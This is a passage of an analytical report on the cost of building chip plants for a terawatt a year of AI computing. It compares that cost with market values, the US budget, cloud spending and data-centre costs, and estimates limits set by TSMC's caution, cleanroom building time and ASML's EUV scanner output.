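Tom's Hardware compared the $5 trillion with the market values of Nvidia ($4.34 trillion), Apple ($3.71 trillion) and Alphabet ($3.5 trillion), and concluded that Musk would have to raise more than the world's most valuable companies were worth. The $5 trillion was more than any one of them was worth, but less than their combined value of $11.6 trillion. By October 30 Apple had reached $5.03 trillion and Nvidia $4.93 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026). Apple was then worth slightly more than Bernstein's low estimate.

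The comparison with Nvidia changed even faster in November.

| Date in 2026 | Nvidia's market value | $5 trillion as a multiple of it | $8 trillion as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $4.34 trillion | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| October 30 | $4.93 trillion | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| November 20 | about $3 trillion | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| November 23 | about $4 trillion | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The November values come from Hong (2026), *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*. Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in market value in a day because its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after he resigned. Nvidia had no more money to spend that Monday than on the Friday before, and a chip plant cost the same.

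A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The price comes from the shares investors trade that day, and anyone who buys an existing share pays the previous owner, not the company. To raise $5 trillion at its October 30 price, Nvidia would have to double its number of shares, and the price would fall long before it had sold them all.

Cash from operations is a better measure of what a company can afford. Microsoft generated almost $183 billion in its latest financial year, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that rate, Microsoft would need 27 years to pay for $5 trillion of plants and 44 years for $8 trillion, even if it stopped building data centres.

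Market values give some indication of the profits the plants would have to earn, since investors set share prices by what they expect companies to earn. If investors wanted a return of 10% a year on $8 trillion, the plants would have to make $800 billion a year in profit, six times Microsoft's latest annual profit of nearly $134 billion. No single company could promise that, so a programme of this size would have to involve most of the chip industry and its customers.

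### The US federal budget

The headline of the same Tom's Hardware article put Bernstein's $5 trillion at more than 70% of the yearly US government budget, then about $7 trillion. Federal spending usually changes by only a few per cent a year, so $7 trillion is still a reasonable round figure for late 2026. The central estimate of $8 trillion is about 115% of that figure.

The percentage would be meaningful only if the government had to pay for all the plants in one year. Spread over ten years, $8 trillion is $0.8 trillion a year, or 11% of the budget. That is somewhat less than US defence spending this fiscal year, which Quiroz-Gutierrez puts at roughly $1 trillion.

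Even 11% would be very hard to find. Pensions, health programmes, other benefits set by law and interest on the national debt make up roughly three quarters of federal spending. Defence accounts for about half of the rest. Congress would have to raise taxes, borrow more or cut programmes that voters value.

But governments seldom buy whole chip plants. If all $8 trillion of plants were in the United States, a tax credit at the 25% US rate mentioned earlier would cost $2 trillion. Spread over ten years, that is $200 billion a year, or about 3% of the federal budget. The budget comparison is most useful for judging how much a government could subsidise, and it suggests that even the largest government could be only a minority investor in plants for a terawatt a year.

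### Sam Altman's $7 trillion

Sums of this size were in the news two years before Terafab. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was looking for investors in an expansion of chipmaking that might cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Altman had met officials from the United Arab Emirates, the Japanese investor SoftBank and TSMC. Under the proposal, outside investors would pay for dozens of plants, established chipmakers would run them, and OpenAI would be a major customer.

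The chip industry was sceptical. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in June 2024 that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe". The New York Times later reported that Altman had asked for 36 plants as well as data centres, and that TSMC's executives thought even a few extra plants would be a serious financial risk. Jensen Huang objected that computers would keep getting faster, so the world would need fewer of them than such a sum implied.

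Altman never raised the money, and OpenAI turned to data centres instead. In January 2025 it joined SoftBank and the software company Oracle in announcing Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on US data centres over four years. Tom's Hardware calls Altman's earlier plan a failure and points out that its cost was similar to Bernstein's estimate for Terafab.

The similarity is misleading because the two sums cover different things. At $30 billion each, 36 plants would cost about $1.1 trillion. Dividing $7 trillion by 36 gives $194 billion per plant, far above any published price for one. Most of Altman's $7 trillion must have been for data centres and the power to run them, whereas Bernstein's estimate covers only chip plants.

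Altman's request for 36 plants looks less extreme now than it did in 2024. TSMC is building or converting nine phases a year, and at that rate would reach 36 in four years. The comparison is inexact, because some of these phases are conversions and Altman may have meant plants much larger than one phase. TSMC is also expanding because customers have placed orders, and it is paying from its own revenue, whereas Altman had asked it to commit to the plants before that demand existed.

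### What the cloud companies spend

The largest buyers of AI chips already spend so much that a multi-year programme of several trillion dollars is easier to picture. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the 2026 spending plans of the four largest buyers.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
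| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **over $640 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

That is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion, which would bring the total for five companies to as much as $828 billion. The banks Evercore and Bank of America expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the original four could spend that much alone.

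The figures are an imperfect measure of spending on AI. Amazon's total includes its retail business, and only about $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter was for its cloud division. But companies can also add data centres without reporting the full cost as capital spending. Meta has committed to pay a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will then lease the buildings.

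The four companies would take 11 years to spend $8 trillion at their 2026 rate, or eight years at $1 trillion a year. Tom's Hardware wrote that $5 trillion could come only from governments, sovereign wealth funds, cloud companies and capital markets acting together, and doubted that even this was possible. That judgement is fair for a single fundraising round but less convincing for money that companies would spend year by year, since the same four have spent over $2 trillion on capital projects in their history, about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026.

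However, they have little cash left for chip plants. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. At the central estimate of $8 billion for each gigawatt of yearly output, $62 billion would pay for plants that make about eight gigawatts of chips a year. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google, Meta and SpaceX all spent more than their operations brought in.

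To spend much more, these companies will have to borrow, sell shares or earn more from AI. Amazon has told analysts it can fund its plans. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, warns that heavy borrowing by technology companies could make it more expensive for other businesses to raise money.

Cloud companies help pay for chip plants without owning them, because the price of each chip they buy includes part of the cost of the plants that made it. They can also commit to purchases years ahead, which gives suppliers a reason to build. At the end of September Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026 and more than a tenth of the central estimate for a terawatt's plants. Only part of that money will reach chipmakers, because the commitments also cover energy and other supplies.

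### The cost per year of building

The yearly cost depends on how quickly the plants are built. The table spreads $8 trillion evenly over three periods. It compares each yearly cost with the roughly $197 billion that SEMI's forecasts imply for 300 mm fabs and their equipment in 2026, with the four cloud companies' spending, and with world investment and output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and about a quarter of it, or $30 trillion, goes into investment of all kinds, including houses and power stations.

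| Time to build | Cost per year | Multiple of world spending on 300 mm fabs | Multiple of four cloud companies' spending | Share of world investment | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 2.2 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 10 years | $0.8 trillion | 4.1 | 1.1 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 20 years | $0.4 trillion | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

In the table, the cost is largest relative to spending on 300 mm fabs. Even if construction took 20 years, chipmakers would have to spend twice as much each year on plants for a terawatt of AI compute as they now spend on all 300 mm fabs, including those that make older chips or chips for phones and cars. The world economy could absorb the cost over ten years, but the chip industry would have to become several times larger.

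Spreading the total evenly also leaves out the cost of replacing tools. If tools make up three quarters of the total and last ten years, maintaining capacity for a terawatt a year would require $0.6 trillion of new tools every year after the first decade. A 20-year programme would have to replace its earliest tools before finishing its last plants, so it would cost well above $0.4 trillion a year.

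World output is a better yardstick than US output because much of the spending crosses borders. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the AI boom had raised American investment much more than American output, because the country imports a large share of its AI hardware. US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104% in the first quarter of 2025, but much of that money went to factories in Asia. Plants in Taiwan and South Korea draw on those countries' savings and workers as well as on American customers' money, so dividing their cost by US output would overstate the burden on the United States and ignore the burden elsewhere.

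### Plants and the data centres they fill

Chip plants, with their cost spread over five years of output, cost about 3% as much as the data centres that use their chips, based on Patel's estimate that data centres cost $50 billion per gigawatt. The table extends that earlier calculation to the low and high plant costs and to a plant life of ten years. The shares would be slightly smaller using the former ASML engineer's figure of $59 billion per gigawatt, which includes power plants.

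| Estimate of plant cost | Plants for a gigawatt a year | Share if they run for 5 years | Share if they run for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $4.7 billion | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Central | $8.0 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| High | $13.6 billion | 5.4% | 2.7% |

Owners also expect a return. If they needed 10% a year over five years, the central estimate of plant cost would rise from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion per gigawatt, about 4% of the data centre's cost. Doubling the price of every chip plant would therefore add only a few per cent to the cost of AI computing, provided chipmakers passed on the extra cost and no more.

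Yearly spending on chip plants is closer to yearly spending on data centres while chip production is growing, because chipmakers have to pay for new plants before they can sell the output. If the world makes 20 gigawatts of AI chips this year, the data centres for them cost about $1 trillion. Plants to raise production by half would cost only $80 billion, or 8% of that, and plants to double it would cost $160 billion, or 16%.

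The $1 trillion in this example is close to Patel's March estimate of 2026 capital spending across the AI supply chain. The comparison is rough because Patel's figure includes deposits for later years and leaves out some of what companies paid in earlier years for data centres opening in 2026.

At larger scales, the cost of data centres becomes the greater problem.

| AI chips made per year | Chip plants, paid for once | Data centres, every year | Data centres as a share of world output |
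|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gigawatts | $0.16 trillion | $1.0–1.2 trillion | about 1% |
| 100 gigawatts | $0.8 trillion | $5.0–5.9 trillion | 4–5% |
| 1 terawatt | $8 trillion | $50–59 trillion | 42–49% |

Building data centres for a terawatt of new AI chips every year would cost nearly twice what the world now invests in everything each year. A world that could afford that could easily pay for the chip plants. Comparing Bernstein's $5 trillion with Nvidia's market value or the US budget draws attention to the plants, which would cost less than the data centres.

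Most of the data-centre cost would also recur. Google told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres that last seven to 40 years. If all servers lasted six years, producing a terawatt of chips a year would build up a fleet of six terawatts, after which new chips would only replace worn-out ones. By Google's proportions, replacing the servers would still cost $33 trillion to $38 trillion a year. Musk has compared one terawatt to twice the average electrical power that the United States generates, so the fleet would need about 12 times that average.

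Musk wants to put 80% of Terafab's computing in orbit, and the cost of data centres on the ground is a poor guide to that of satellites. The other 20%, or 200 gigawatts a year, would need ordinary data centres costing $10 trillion to $12 trillion a year, which is still more than a third of world investment.

These comparisons use today's economy, and AI might make the economy much larger. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that revenue from new AI data centres could soon add about as much to US output as the investment in them has. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel about the limits on AI computing, goes much further. He argues that an Nvidia H100 would pay for itself within a couple of months if it could do nearly as much as an office worker who produces at least $100,000 of value a year. Data centres costing several times today's total would then be easy to finance.

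The same argument is harder to apply to a terawatt a year. A terawatt would take 600 million Blackwell accelerators, about 200 times as many as Nvidia reportedly shipped in 2025, according to the former ASML engineer. If each produced $100,000 of value a year, the total would be $60 trillion, enough to cover the cost of their data centres in about a year. But $60 trillion is half of current world output, and another 600 million accelerators would be added the next year. The price of the work they do would almost certainly fall as the supply grew.

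Current rents give a more cautious estimate. Customers pay $10 billion to $13 billion a year to rent a gigawatt of AI computing, so a five-year contract brings in $50 billion to $65 billion, roughly what the data centre costs to build. At those rents, five terawatts would cost customers $50 trillion to $65 trillion a year. AI would have to expand the world economy enormously, or data-centre capacity would have to cost far less per gigawatt, before anyone could sell a terawatt of chips every year.

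## Whether money, time or machinery limits chip supply

Until at least 2030, building time and machinery limit the supply of AI chips more than money does. Chipmakers could afford to expand faster, but they lack finished cleanrooms, and a new fab takes two to three years to build. ASML's scanner output would allow roughly 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, but the memory fabs due by then would support much less. Money, building time and machinery would each prevent the industry from producing a terawatt of chips a year.

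### The argument from cost

The argument that chip plants cost too much for AI compute to grow as forecast depends on four claims: existing plants can't make many more AI chips, each extra gigawatt of AI chips a year requires about $8 billion of new plants, companies can't or won't spend enough to build them, and more money would produce more chips within the forecast period. If the last claim is false, something other than cost is limiting supply.

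The claim about existing plants is largely right. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving little to divert from other products. They calculated that diverting a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for phones in 2026 would yield about 0.7 million Rubin accelerators, enough for only two gigawatts.

Memory makers have little more room to shift production from consumer devices to AI. A 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM, measured in bits. But HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as standard DRAM, so the freed wafers would add HBM equal to only 20% to 26% of that demand.

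The next table tests whether companies could pay for new plants. It starts from current output of about 20 gigawatts a year, prices them at the central estimate of $8 billion per gigawatt, and spreads the spending over four years. The last column compares the yearly cost with the roughly $197 billion that SEMI's forecasts imply for all 300 mm fabs in 2026.

| Target output per year | Cost of new plants | Cost per year | Multiple of 2026 world spending |
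|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gigawatts | $0.24 trillion | $60 billion | 0.3 |
| 200 gigawatts | $1.44 trillion | $360 billion | 1.8 |
| 1 terawatt | $7.84 trillion | $1.96 trillion | 10 |

The argument that cost limits chip supply fails at 50 gigawatts a year. The yearly cost is about what TSMC is spending in 2026, and SEMI's forecasts imply that world spending will grow by a similar amount by 2028.

The case that money limits chip supply is weak at 200 gigawatts. Chipmakers would have to spend $360 billion, which is far more than anyone forecasts but only about half of what the four largest cloud companies are spending this year. The data centres would cost $10 trillion a year, and anyone who could afford that could also afford the plants.

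At a terawatt the argument succeeds, although the data centres would become unaffordable well before the plants did.

### Why chipmakers hold back

TSMC's customers have been asking for more chips than it can make. In January 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that cloud companies had told him to ignore every other shortage, because TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Wei had also checked the supply of power, turbines, racks and cooling, and found no problem. Yet TSMC's capital spending barely grew after 2021, and it fell in both 2023 and 2024 while cloud companies were racing to build AI data centres.

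TSMC was cautious because it bears the loss if demand falls. Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about the $52 billion to $56 billion that TSMC then planned to spend in 2026, and said careless investment would be a "big disaster" for the company. Most of a foundry's costs are for plants and tools, and these costs stay the same when orders drop.

Suppose TSMC spends $15 billion on a 3 nm phase that can start 25,000 wafers a month, including $12 billion for tools that it writes off over five years. At $20,000 a wafer, the phase brings in $6 billion a year when it runs at full capacity. If orders fall by half, TSMC loses $3 billion of yearly revenue but still has to write off $2.4 billion a year for the tools.

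The cloud companies face the opposite risk, that too little capacity gets built. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the same plant supplies logic for about 5.5 gigawatts of AI chips a year, which rent for $55 billion to $71 billion a year. If TSMC doesn't build the plant, it gives up $6 billion of yearly sales, and the cloud companies miss out on about ten times as much in rental revenue.

Patel says that suppliers are wary after repeated booms and busts, and that each one plans for a little less than its customers request, so the shortfall grows along the supply chain. Patel also says that TSMC prefers to give capacity to ordinary processors over AI chips, because it expects steadier demand for the processors. TSMC's total capacity historically grew by only about 5% to 9% a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

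The best-known criticism of this caution is *TSMC Risk*, an article in Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery that calls TSMC a brake on the growth of AI. Thompson argues that TSMC has passed the risk of a wrong forecast to the cloud companies, which lose sales when chips are short. He thinks pleading with TSMC won't help, because that means asking the company to take the risk back. His remedy is competition from Intel or Samsung, since TSMC would invest more if it feared losing customers for good.

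Thompson concedes that TSMC is acting rationally, because excess capacity could turn its large profits into losses and depress its prices for years. The proposed remedy also requires chip designers to take a risk. Moving a chip to another company's process takes years and the result may be worse, so each designer would rather leave it to others.

Since January, TSMC has raised its 2026 budget by about $8 billion, and it now plans five or six new plants abroad as well as the 13 in Taiwan. 张 reports that Wei told investors TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, so competition may be having some of the effect Thompson wanted. But TSMC's spending has only doubled since 2024, while the four largest cloud companies have nearly tripled theirs.

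### Moving the risk to customers

Customers can take on some of TSMC's risk by paying early or signing contracts they can't cancel. Patel says Nvidia got its large share of 3 nm capacity because it was willing to make such commitments well before Google and Amazon did. In March, Patel put Nvidia's long-term contracts at $90 billion and said the company was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. Nvidia has also prepaid $1.5 billion to Amkor, a chip-packaging company.

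Chipmakers are now making commitments to toolmakers too. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* reports that ASML's customers have begun to make down payments with their orders. In a video interview that ASML (2026) published in July, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that logic and memory chipmakers were signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which encouraged them to order scanners further ahead. By October, some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

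A contract protects a chipmaker only if the customer can pay, so TSMC checks cloud companies' finances, construction plans and power supplies before it adds capacity. It has also sent a team to the United States to inspect progress. According to 박, TSMC said in October that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for these limits. On the same day, shares in Samsung, SK hynix and other Asian technology companies fell sharply, partly because investors doubted that AI companies could keep raising money.

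Subsidies reduce the amount a chipmaker stands to lose, but they don't bring in orders. The US tax credit, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025, would cut the cost of the $15 billion plant in the example by up to $5.25 billion. If the plant then stood half empty, TSMC would still have almost $10 billion of its own money in it. The $30 million that Texas offered Terafab is too small to affect the decision whether to build.

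Customers could afford to go much further. A guarantee from cloud companies for the entire $15 billion would equal only 5% to 6% of the cost of the data centres that would use one year's output of the plant's chips. Customers can therefore overcome chipmakers' reluctance with financial guarantees, which would not be possible if capital were really in short supply.

### Building time and cleanrooms

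Money that chipmakers commit now will add little to output before 2029. Wei said in January that a fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC's spending in 2026 would add almost nothing that year and only a little in 2027. A data centre takes less than a year to build, and Patel says Amazon has built some in eight months. Demand for chips can therefore rise much faster than chipmakers can increase supply.

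Production ramps up slowly after a plant is built. TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips in the last quarter of 2025, but they made up only 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Wei expects yearly 2 nm output to double in 2027.

The wait also depends on the site and the builder. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, which it expects to start production in the first half of 2028. It announced its second Arizona fab in 2022 and expects production there in late 2027. A newcomer without a licensed process would need the longest, because it would first have to develop its own, which Tom's Hardware estimates takes more than five years for a leading-edge process.

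In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues concluded that a lack of cleanroom space was limiting production of both 3 nm logic and memory. TSMC couldn't buy more tools because it had nowhere to put them. It was running its 3 nm lines beyond their rated capacity and moving some process steps to other fabs to get more wafers out of its existing plants. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. They described packaging as tight but easing, partly because TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make.

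Most of this still held in late 2026. TSMC said in October that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and Wei couldn't say whether the gap would then widen or narrow. Micron plans to put most of its extra spending into buildings, which suggests that memory makers are short of space. But TSMC now says the supply of chipmaking tools is tight too, so finishing more cleanrooms might not raise output as quickly as the March analysis implied.

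The part about packaging has held up less well. TSMC was still short of packaging capacity in July, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Outside firms were helping to close the gap, but more slowly than one would expect from how quickly packaging plants can be built.

Building time does little to limit chip supply at 50 gigawatts a year. By Patel's wafer counts, the extra 30 gigawatts would take about 150,000 wafer starts per month of logic and 430,000 of DRAM. TSMC aims to add about 170,000 at 2 nm in 2027 and 2028, and SK hynix's M15X and first Yongin fab should together reach 440,000 of DRAM by 2030. AI chips won't get all of that capacity, but other companies are also building fabs.

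Reaching 200 gigawatts a year by 2030 looks much harder. It would take another 37 logic phases of 25,000 WSPM each. TSMC could finish about that many in four years if all nine of the phases it works on each year were new capacity for AI. Memory is further behind, because the same target requires about 2.6 million more WSPM of DRAM, equal to seven fabs the size of the first one at Yongin.

The DRAM projects with reported capacities add only about 0.7 million WSPM by 2030. That figure includes M15X, the first Yongin fab, the new line at Samsung's P4 and the equipment Samsung may order for P5 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to AI, it would support about 50 more gigawatts a year. Micron's new fabs and the second Yongin fab will add more, but they would have to supply almost three times as much as the projects already counted.

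Workers may also be scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that a leading-edge fab employs 4,000 to 7,000 workers at the peak of construction, and that TSMC had to send 500 people from Taiwan to finish its first Arizona phase. It estimates that Terafab would need more than 150 fabs and over 300,000 skilled staff to produce a terawatt a year. The article's figure of 1,500 employees per fab implies only 225,000 for 150 fabs, but even that is almost three times TSMC's workforce at the end of 2024.

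### The ceiling set by EUV scanners

Patel expects the main limit to shift to EUV scanners by 2028 or 2029. The estimate starts with the number of times a scanner has to expose a wafer, which Patel calls a pass. Each 3 nm wafer takes about 20 EUV passes:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes per gigawatt

The 5 nm wafers and DRAM bring the total to about 2 million. If a 5 nm wafer takes 14 passes, this leaves nearly five for each DRAM wafer, the same as in the earlier comparison of logic and DRAM plants. Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

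75 × 8,760 hours × 0.90 = 0.59 million passes a year

2 million ÷ 0.59 million = 3.4 scanners per gigawatt a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5

Patel puts the number of scanners already in use at 250 to 300, and expected ASML to make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That comes to roughly 700 by the end of the decade:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

Sam Altman wants OpenAI to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. By this measure that is possible, since it would use about a quarter of the scanners. Fifty gigawatts a year, which is about the same rate, would take 175 scanners, fewer than chipmakers already have.

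ASML has since raised its production plans. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into a further 30% for 2028. Morningstar takes this to mean 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass 100 a year about two years earlier than Patel expected. Euronext reports that customers have booked nearly all output through 2027, and that the plan allows for orders from Terafab.

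Fouquet said in October that ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028 would still not fully meet demand, and that ASML was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028. The company began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

Buyers can afford more scanners, since the 3.5 needed to make chips for a gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion and the data centre itself costs $50 billion. But ASML depends on suppliers that can't expand quickly. Patel thinks Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors, has fewer than 1,000 people on this work. The former ASML engineer says that Zeiss finishes the mirrors by hand, and that the companies making the lasers, light sources and moving stages are also working at full capacity. Once a machine is delivered, the customer needs months to install and test it.

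The table shows how the ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Ceiling in 2030 (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|
| A quarter of scanner time goes to phones, PCs and other products | 150 |
| Scanners delivered during 2030 arrive too late to count | 170 |
| DRAM wafers take seven EUV passes instead of five | 170 |
| ASML makes 110 scanners a year from 2028, for a total of 810 | 230 |
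| A gigawatt takes 26,000 wafers of 3 nm instead of 55,000 | 280 |
| Every scanner works 50% faster | 300 |

The total of 810 starts from the former ASML engineer's count of about 330 scanners in use at the end of 2025. The count of 26,000 wafers comes from the earlier check against the contents of a Rubin rack. The last row uses ASML's goal of raising its scanners' rated speed from 220 to about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. That speed is optimistic for the whole fleet, since some older machines can't reach it. Some improvement is already under way, because ASML sells upgrades for installed scanners. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) puts these sales at €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than expected.

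Several of these changes are likely to happen together. If ASML reaches 810 scanners, but the 110 from 2030 come too late and the other 700 spend a quarter of their time on other products, the ceiling is 150 gigawatts a year. With the lower wafer count as well, it rises to about 210. Patel's figure of 200 is therefore a reasonable upper limit, but not a forecast.

Designers could get around the ceiling by returning to 7 nm chips, which chipmakers can produce with older scanners. Dwarkesh Patel suggested this in the interview, pointing out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell chip. Dylan Patel replied that the actual loss in performance would be much larger, because AI models run across many chips and data moves far more slowly between chips than within them. On some tasks Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, although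 TSMC makes both on closely related processes. Dylan Patel still thinks designers might turn to 7 nm if compute became valuable enough.

### Why the scanner counts for a terawatt differ

At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, a terawatt a year would take 3,500 scanners. The former ASML engineer's essay puts the number at about 430.

| | Patel | Former ASML engineer |
|---|---|---|
| EUV passes for a terawatt of chips | 2 billion | 0.7 billion |
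| Wafers exposed per hour | 75 | 220 |
| Share of time running | 90% | 85% |
| Passes per scanner per year | 0.59 million | 1.64 million |
| Scanners | 3,500 | 430 |

Patel's figures imply almost three times as many passes, and just over a third as many passes per scanner. Together these differences account for nearly all of the eightfold gap.

Patel's figure for scanner speed is closer to the speeds scanners reach in practice than the essay's, which is the rated speed of ASML's newest model at a standard dose of light. Many scanners in use are older and slower, and layers that need a higher dose take longer to expose.

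A rough count of current production supports the lower speed. Suppose chipmakers produce 4 million leading-edge logic wafers a year with 20 EUV passes each, and 20 million DRAM wafers (three times SK hynix's present capacity) with five passes each. These assumptions are generous, because older generations use fewer passes. Even so, the total is only 180 million passes a year, or about 0.55 million for each of the 330 scanners in use at the end of 2025. A new plant with only the latest scanners should exceed this average, but probably won't triple it.

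The number of passes is harder to settle. The essay allows 420 million passes for logic (28 million wafers at 15 passes each) and 280 million for everything else. But its 4.8 billion HBM stacks would take about 100 million DRAM wafers a year, even with only eight dies in each stack. At five passes per wafer, HBM alone would need 510 million passes, so the essay's total looks too low. Patel's total is probably too high, since the logic wafer count behind it is about twice what the chips in a Rubin rack seem to require.

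Adding 510 million passes for HBM to the essay's 420 million for logic gives 930 million, which would take about 1,600 scanners at Patel's scanner speed. The essay's estimate elsewhere that 50 to 100 gigawatts a year would take 80 to 160 scanners supports a similar number. That is 1.6 scanners per gigawatt, almost four times the rate in the essay's terawatt calculation.

A range of 1,600 to 3,500 scanners is therefore more realistic than 430. If ASML delivered enough scanners for a fleet of 810 by 2030 and then made 110 a year, the fleet would not reach 1,600 until around 2038, or 3,500 until the mid-2050s, even if no scanner wore out and all of them made AI chips.

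Tom's Hardware estimated a much larger total of 12,600 scanners because it counted older types as well as EUV. It assumed 100 machines for each of 126 logic fabs and calculated that ASML would need 70 years to supply them at its 2025 rate. Without the second allowance for yield, the total falls to 10,500. ASML could deliver that many in about 32 years at the 330 machines a year it is considering for 2028, but this excludes the scanners that memory fabs would need.

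## Turning a spending path into a forecast of AI compute

If chipmakers spend what the trade association SEMI expects, annual production of AI chips will rise from about 20 gigawatts in 2026 to about 70 in 2030 and 160 in 2035. These are central estimates based on several rough inputs, and reasonable changes to the inputs put the 2030 figure between 38 and 115 gigawatts. The share of spending that adds capacity for AI affects the 2030 figure more than the price of a plant does.

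### From spending to gigawatts

The calculation adds three sources of supply:

AI chip output = existing output + output moved from other products + (plant spending × share that adds AI capacity ÷ capital cost of a gigawatt a year)

The forecaster counts only spending that came early enough for the plants to have opened, then checks the resulting gigawatts against the supply of the scarcest input, such as EUV scanners or memory, and lowers the figure if that supply is too small. Multiplying the gigawatts by computing power per watt gives the compute.

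If each gigawatt of yearly output costs $5 billion to $17 billion, $100 billion spent entirely on new AI capacity adds 6 to 20 gigawatts of yearly output. At the central cost of $8 billion, it adds 12.5. But the totals that SEMI and the chipmakers publish also include other spending. Research and recurring equipment needs, for example, made up 15% of what TSMC's board approved in November 2026, and SEMI's figures for 300 mm fabs include flash memory and chips for phones and cars.

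The central path below deducts 20% for replacement and research, then counts half of the rest as AI capacity, which leaves 40% of the total. Using half is a judgement, because chipmakers don't publish the split. On this basis, $100 billion of general fab spending adds only five gigawatts a year.

The delay between spending and production depends on when the company pays. With the payment schedule used earlier for a programme of many plants (10%, 20%, 40% and 30% over four years), the company spends the average dollar about two years before the plant's first year of production. A slow ramp lengthens the delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that such delays will slow investment, because companies that need new fabs must commit money further ahead and would rather expand in stages, so that they can stop if the results disappoint.

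Current output is also uncertain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates from Nvidia's sales that the world produces the equivalent of about 5 million Blackwell chips a year, enough to fill roughly nine gigawatts of racks. It also cites an estimate that Nvidia's supply doubles every ten months.

An estimate based on packaging gives a somewhat higher figure. Morgan Stanley's estimates, reproduced in Martin Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, imply that TSMC's customers will use about a million CoWoS wafers in 2026, 60% of them for Nvidia. A million wafers would be enough to package 26 gigawatts of Blackwell chips. The paths below start from 20 gigawatts.

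### Wafers moved from phones and PCs

Chipmakers can raise the supply of AI chips without building a new plant by using wafers that would have gone into phones and PCs. This takes months instead of years, but the same wafer capacity can be switched to AI chips only once.

The room for AI to take wafers from other uses has shrunk quickly. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated that Nvidia used about 0.5% of the world's leading-edge wafers, which in theory left room for a hundredfold increase. By 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips were using 10% to 12% of advanced logic, which left room for an eight- to tenfold increase. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to use 86% of 3 nm wafers in 2027. Taking all the rest would then raise AI's supply by only 16%.

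Before then, moving 3 nm wafers from phones to AI chips would add several gigawatts. Chiam and colleagues estimate phone makers' use of 3 nm at 437,000 wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of them would yield about 100,000 Rubin accelerators or 300,000 of Google's TPU v7 chips. Moving all of them would add about eight gigawatts a year, using Dylan Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. The rise in AI's share of 3 nm wafers from 60% to 86% gives a similar result. If all AI chips used that process, the rise would increase 20 gigawatts by a little under nine.

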